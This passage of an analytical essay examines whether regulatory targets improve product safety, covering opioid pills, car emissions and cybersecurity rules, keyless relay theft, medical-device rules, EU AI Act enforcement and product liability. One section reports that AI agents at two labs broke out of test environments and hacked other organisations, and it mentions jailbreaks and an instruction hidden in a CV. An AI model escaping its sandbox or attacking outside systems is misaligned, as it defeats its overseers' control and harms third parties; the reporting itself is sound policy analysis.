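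People entering treatment may differ from other users, so economists looked at deaths across the whole country. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been common, as would be expected if the new pill led people to switch to heroin. They attributed as much as 80 per cent of the threefold national rise in heroin deaths to the new pill. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) concluded that each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

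At about the same time, states closed clinics that sold prescriptions freely, and heroin became cheaper and easier to find in many places. A nationwide increase in the heroin supply cannot by itself explain why the rise followed earlier OxyContin misuse so closely, but supply may have grown fastest where dealers expected new customers. Exactly how much of the rise came from switching is therefore uncertain, but the interviews and the comparison of states together are strong evidence that switching was substantial.

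The new pill met its own target, since fewer people crushed OxyContin, but it may not have reduced overdose deaths and may have increased them.

### Why some targets worked

| | Target | Could companies tell what would bring them closer? | Consequence of missing it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Grams per mile in a set test | Yes | No sales, though Congress moved the deadlines | New cars about 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970 |
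| Delaney Clause | No additive that causes cancer at any dose | Only by removing the substance | A ban, with growing exceptions | No demonstrated effect on cancer |
| Safety caps | At least 80 per cent of children fail to open the package | Yes | The product cannot legally be sold in that package | About 700 children's lives saved, by the CPSC's estimate |
| Harder opioid pills | "Meaningfully deter" abuse | Yes for crushing, less so for addiction | No special label | Less OxyContin misuse, more heroin deaths |

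In the two clear successes, car emissions and safety caps, everyone could measure progress as a number. A carmaker that cut emissions from 3 grams to 1.5 had made progress even though it still missed the limit of 0.41. Under the Delaney Clause, by contrast, a company that halved the amount of a cancer-causing additive was as much in breach as before. Engineers also knew what to try. They could burn the fuel more completely or clean the exhaust, and a packaging designer could watch children open a cap and change it.

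Companies also had to believe that regulators would impose the penalty. The threat to close the car industry was too large to be believed, while the threat to keep cars without converters out of California was small enough to carry out. Drug companies could comply with the packaging rule by changing a cap, so regulators had no reason to hesitate to enforce it. The defeat devices show that these three conditions are not enough if companies can predict the test and nobody checks the product in ordinary use.

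The third premise is false as a general rule, because the most plainly impossible of these demands led to the catalytic converter. Edelman's theory holds up better because it concerns vague laws with weak enforcement, and none of the successful laws fits that description. His theory also applies most closely to a duty to take "appropriate" measures against risks that a company assesses for itself.

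The successes may not carry over to deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt. Exhaust gas doesn't change in response to a catalytic converter. Young children don't build on earlier children's methods for opening bottles, so a safety cap that passed in 1975 would probably stop about the same share of them today. The opioid users did adapt, and so do people who attack cars and chatbots, which makes a pass rate measured once a poor guide to the following year. A target for resistance to attack would need a test that changes as attackers learn, such as one that measures the time and money a fresh team of experts needs to get past the safeguards.

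## What the current rules have changed in practice

R155 has applied to new car models in the EU since 2022, long enough to have changed some products. American device makers have worked under section 524B since 2023. Some of the AI Act's duties on misuse have only just become enforceable, and the rest do not apply yet. The best test of any of these rules would compare products sold under it with similar products sold without it. Such comparisons are rare, so most of the evidence is before-and-after figures and companies' own explanations.

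### Car models that left the market

When R155 took effect for existing models in 2024, carmakers stopped selling several of them in the EU. Porsche dropped the petrol Macan, which dated from 2014, and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman. According to BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024), the company would have had to redevelop the cars' electrical architecture, which it considered too expensive and slow. DW reports that Volkswagen dropped the Up city car and the Transporter T6.1 van. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said a completely new electronic architecture "would simply be too expensive".

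S&P Global Mobility, a market research company, examined press reports about nine models and attributed only five of the withdrawals to R155: three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. This conflicts with what Volkswagen's executives said about their own cars, perhaps partly because some of these models were due to retire soon anyway and R155 only brought the date forward. The company also says that upgrading an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. A $1 million upgrade adds $10 per car if spread over 100,000 cars but $1,000 per car if spread over 1,000, so it makes sense to drop a model that sells slowly or is near the end of its life.

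The withdrawals are evidence against the third premise, that impossible demands lead to box-ticking. If documents alone could satisfy R155, Porsche would have produced them and kept selling the Macan.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence that cars became harder to hack. A model can fall short of R155 because its electronics are expensive to redesign, even if nobody knows how to hack it. R155 did not take older cars off the road, and DW reports that Porsche planned to keep selling the petrol models in countries with less strict rules. Some drivers outside the EU lost them too, because carmakers build fewer right-hand-drive cars. According to Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations*, most of the affected models would also disappear from right-hand-drive markets. Hogg (2024) expected Chinese brands to benefit as buyers chose other cars. No published test appears to show whether those cars resist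 attacks better than the withdrawn ones.

### Keyless theft

Independent testers have better data on relay attacks, which target cars with keyless entry. These cars unlock when they detect the owner's key nearby. In a relay attack, one thief holds a radio amplifier near the house where the key is, and another stands beside the car with a second amplifier. The car receives the real key's signal and unlocks. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the thieves only pass the signal on. The car has to measure how far away the key is, which newer systems do by timing the radio signal.

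The German motoring club ADAC has tested this attack for years by trying to open and start cars without the key. In 2019 it unlocked and started 230 of 237 cars, and only three resisted completely, according to Auto Express' *Almost all keyless car systems vulnerable to relay attacks*. CarLock Systems' *ADAC*, a page by a security vendor, lists the club's running totals up to August 2023. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* gives a more recent total. The last column below is calculated from these totals.

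| Running total | Cars tested | Cars protected | Protected among cars added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 360 | 4 (1.1%) | |
| January 2021 | 405 | 11 (2.7%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| November 2021 | 486 | 21 (4.3%) | 10 of 81 (12%) |
| January 2023 | 567 | 29 (5.1%) | 8 of 81 (10%) |
| August 2023 | 616 | 44 (7.1%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| 2026 | More than 800 | About 15% | Roughly 40% |

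Only 15 per cent of all the cars ADAC has tested are protected, but the share among recent additions is much higher. The running total understates progress because it still includes every car that failed in 2019. Motor1's *Jaguar Land Rover gets top marks in keyless security* put the share at 9 per cent when ADAC had tested just over 700 cars, so most of the improvement seems to be very recent.

R155 may have contributed to this improvement, since its Annex 5 lists the manipulation of remote keys among the threats that carmakers must consider. But Jaguar Land Rover made all three cars that passed in 2019, and it had solved the problem before R155 existed. Insurers and customers also had reasons to demand better keys. ADAC does not choose its cars at random, and its totals do not separate models approved under R155 from older ones. It would be useful to test the same models in a country that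 doesn't apply R155, such as the United States. If the American versions resist relay attacks equally well, the rule is probably not the main cause.

More than half of the cars added since August 2023 still failed. Most new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 have needed approval under R155, so some of the cars that failed almost certainly had that approval. This is consistent with reading R155 as a duty of care, but one manufacturer was already selling a defence in 2019, so it is hard to describe that defence as beyond the state of the art. An authority that approves a car without it in 2026 should at least ask why the maker left it out.

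Theft statistics are harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that 59 per cent of the passenger cars stolen in the Netherlands in 2025 had keyless entry. The figure does not show how many of these thefts used a relay attack, and it means little without the share of all Dutch passenger cars that have keyless entry. If that share were 30 per cent, a keyless car would be more than three times as likely to be stolen as another car, whereas at 59 per cent the two would be equally likely to be stolen.

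### A flaw in approved cars

Approval has not kept software flaws out of cars. In July 2025 researchers at PCA Cyber Security, a company that tests vehicles, published four flaws in Bluetooth software that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda used in their entertainment systems. An attacker within Bluetooth range could combine the flaws to run code on the system, usually after the driver accepted a request to connect. Volkswagen replied that this would not give an attacker control of the steering or brakes.

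The flaws alone do not prove a breach of R155, but the delay in fixing them is more of a problem because the regulation requires carmakers to respond within a reasonable time. The software's supplier issued a fix in September 2024, but some carmakers had not passed it on to drivers by summer 2025. Carmakers' yearly reports to the authorities are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether such delays are getting shorter.

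R155 has certainly changed how carmakers document their work, because approval now depends on a certified management system. The certificates show that somebody is responsible for the risk of attack, but not how many attacks the system has stopped.

### Medical devices and the Illumina settlement

Section 524B has changed what device makers submit, but it is harder to establish whether it has changed the devices. Since October 2023 the FDA has been ready to refuse applications that lack the required cybersecurity information, but there appears to be no public count of how many it has refused or delayed for this reason. In the same month, the FDA began requiring an electronic template for most applications for moderate-risk devices. Applications that use the template go through a technical screening instead of the older acceptance review, so even counts of formal refusals from before and after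 the change would not be comparable.

The letters in which FDA reviewers ask makers to correct deficiencies would be more informative, but the agency does not normally publish them. Even if it did, changes in the number of security problems raised would be hard to interpret. If reviewers raised such problems in 15 per cent of applications in 2022 and 30 per cent in 2024, devices might have become less secure, or reviewers might have started asking better questions. More useful measures would be how many devices had a serious known flaw when they went on sale and how long makers took to release a patch. Hospitals use equipment for many years, so much of what is connected to their networks dates from before section 524B.

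The clearest sign of pressure on a maker comes from a different law, the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money and allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold machines with vulnerable software to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023, without an adequate security programme. The government alleged that Illumina had left security out of its software design, had not properly supported its security staff, and had falsely stated that the software followed ISO and NIST standards. No court established that Illumina was liable. The whistleblower, Erica Lenore, a former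 director at the company, receives $1.9 million of the settlement.

Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, treats the case as a risk that device makers face in addition to FDA enforcement. The case is not evidence about section 524B, which took effect only in the last six months of the period. The allegations depended only on a gap between what Illumina claimed about its software and how it built it, not on an attack or an injured patient. A company that treats compliance as box-ticking, producing documents without doing the work, therefore takes a legal risk with every sale to the government, and any employee who knows about the gap has a financial reason to report it.

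The deterrent is limited, though. The payment was about 0.2 per cent of Illumina's annual revenue, and the law covers only claims for public money. A company could also protect itself by promising less instead of making its products more secure.

### The first months of AI enforcement

Nobody can yet observe the effect of the AI Act's high-risk duties on products such as the CV tool, but the duties on general-purpose models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

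The Commission quickly used the mildest of those powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor what people do with a model after its release. The last question is directly about misuse. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

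The first serious test of these powers concerns attacks by AI agents that no user had requested, rather than misuse by customers. In the summer, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026).

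Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the two companies' incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the opposing argument that the incidents may show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could use yet, and would be much harder to rely on if the agents ran on a model already on sale.

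In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had done none of these to either company's models. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

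A threat of this kind works only if companies believe it, as the history of car emissions showed. The Commission has some of what it needs to be believed. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August, sets out how providers must give the Commission access to their models and how it appoints independent experts, so it does not have to rely on what companies write about themselves. But it may have too few people for the task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

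### What AI developers write down

Those declarations follow the code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Providers of the most powerful models must describe their safeguards and procedures in a "Safety and Security Framework". According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must show who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

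A company could quickly assign people to the four roles. The assignments would matter if those people could, for example, delay a release until the monitoring system had improved, but a framework doesn't show whether they have ever done so. The Commission's report includes a detailed checklist for allocating the roles, which should help companies do it properly but will also help those that only want to look organised.

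The code's effect is also unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the frameworks alone cannot show what it changed. Accepting the code also does not make companies' models equally hard to misuse. The four companies in FAR.AI's tests had all accepted the code's safety chapter, yet two had models that were far easier to jailbreak. This does not prove that either company broke the code, because providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

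### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has more experience with an AI law than the EU does. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers bias, not misuse, but it shows what companies do when an AI rule lets them decide much of how it applies.

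In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another, giving its score less weight, can use without one. If the law covered only 18 of the 391 employers, all of them published their audits, but if it covered 200, only 9 per cent did. An outsider cannot tell how many it covered, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

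Nearly all the published audits showed an impact ratio above 0.8. American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is lower. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the CV tool put forward 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio would be 35/50, or 0.7. Local Law 144 does not require any particular result, but publishing a low one could invite a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* estimates the largest possible fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. If 40 employers commissioned audits, half scored below 0.8, and only those with good scores published, the public would see 20 reassuring reports and none of the low scores.

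The city also did little to find violations. Its consumer protection department relied on complaints, although applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

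A law can produce little more than paperwork, or not even that, even when compliance is possible. Employers in New York could commission an audit and post it online, as the law required. But they were free to decide whether the law covered them, and the city enforced it weakly. That was enough to limit the law's effect, much as Edelman's theory of compliance would predict. The published audits would also be poor evidence about misuse. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected them and describes their contents as statistics on how sex and racial groups fare in hiring. A tool could have good statistics of this kind and still follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

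The AI Act similarly lets a provider decide that a system used in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Unlike New York's law, it requires the provider to document its reasons, so an authority can check them later. The exception also does not apply to systems that profile people, as tools for ranking job applicants normally do.

### Liability when someone exploits a flaw

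Injured people, as well as regulators, can make a company pay for an insecure product. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, they can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive covers software and AI systems. It applies only to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet used it. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

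An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose somebody sends a forged update to a car that accepts unsigned files, the brakes fail, and the driver is entitled to €60,000 for injuries. The carmaker owes the whole sum, even if the forger is never found. If the forger instead had to steal a well-protected signing key, a court might decide that the car was as safe as anyone could expect and therefore not defective, and the driver would get nothing from the carmaker.

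Safety rules make such claims easier to win. If the driver shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes the car was defective, and the carmaker has to prove otherwise. Compliance doesn't protect the carmaker to the same degree. The court takes safety requirements into account but can still find a car with a valid certificate defective, so evidence of compliance may count for more in an audit than in court.

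The directive gives manufacturers only a narrow defence of impossibility. They can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, which is stricter than the generally accepted practice that safety rules call the state of the art. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect that nobody could have fixed. A chatbot provider could hardly argue that jailbreaks were undiscoverable, so it would have to argue that the public is not entitled to expect a chatbot to resist all of them.

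The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale as long as it controls the software. If researchers find a new way to forge glucose readings two years after a pump goes on sale, and the maker could send an update but doesn't, it can be liable for the resulting injuries. If the maker offers the update and the patient carelessly ignores it, a court can reduce the compensation. Patients might have a claim even before anyone attacks them. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled under the older directive that if pacemakers of one model may have a defect, each of them can count as defective, and the maker may have to pay for surgery to replace it. A serious security flaw shared by every implant of one model would be a similar case, although the court was not considering hackers.

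The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not damage to the defective product itself. A driver whose car is stolen in a relay attack therefore can't claim its value under the directive. A job applicant whom the CV tool treats unfairly can't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination alone. It is less clear whether a family could claim if a chatbot helped someone poison their relative. The software is a product, but the preamble says that information is not, and the family would also have to show that the chatbot's answer contributed to the death. The directive thus puts most pressure on the makers of brakes and insulin pumps, and much less on the makers of the AI systems that are hardest to protect from misuse.

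The directive could also make some companies reluctant to look for flaws, because courts can order them to disclose evidence, including an engineer's memo about a vulnerability that nobody fixed. *Null Compliance* describes a similar reluctance among employers, who may prefer not to know how biased their tools are. But not looking is risky too. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, and a carmaker or device maker that never wrote a risk assessment has already broken the safety rules.
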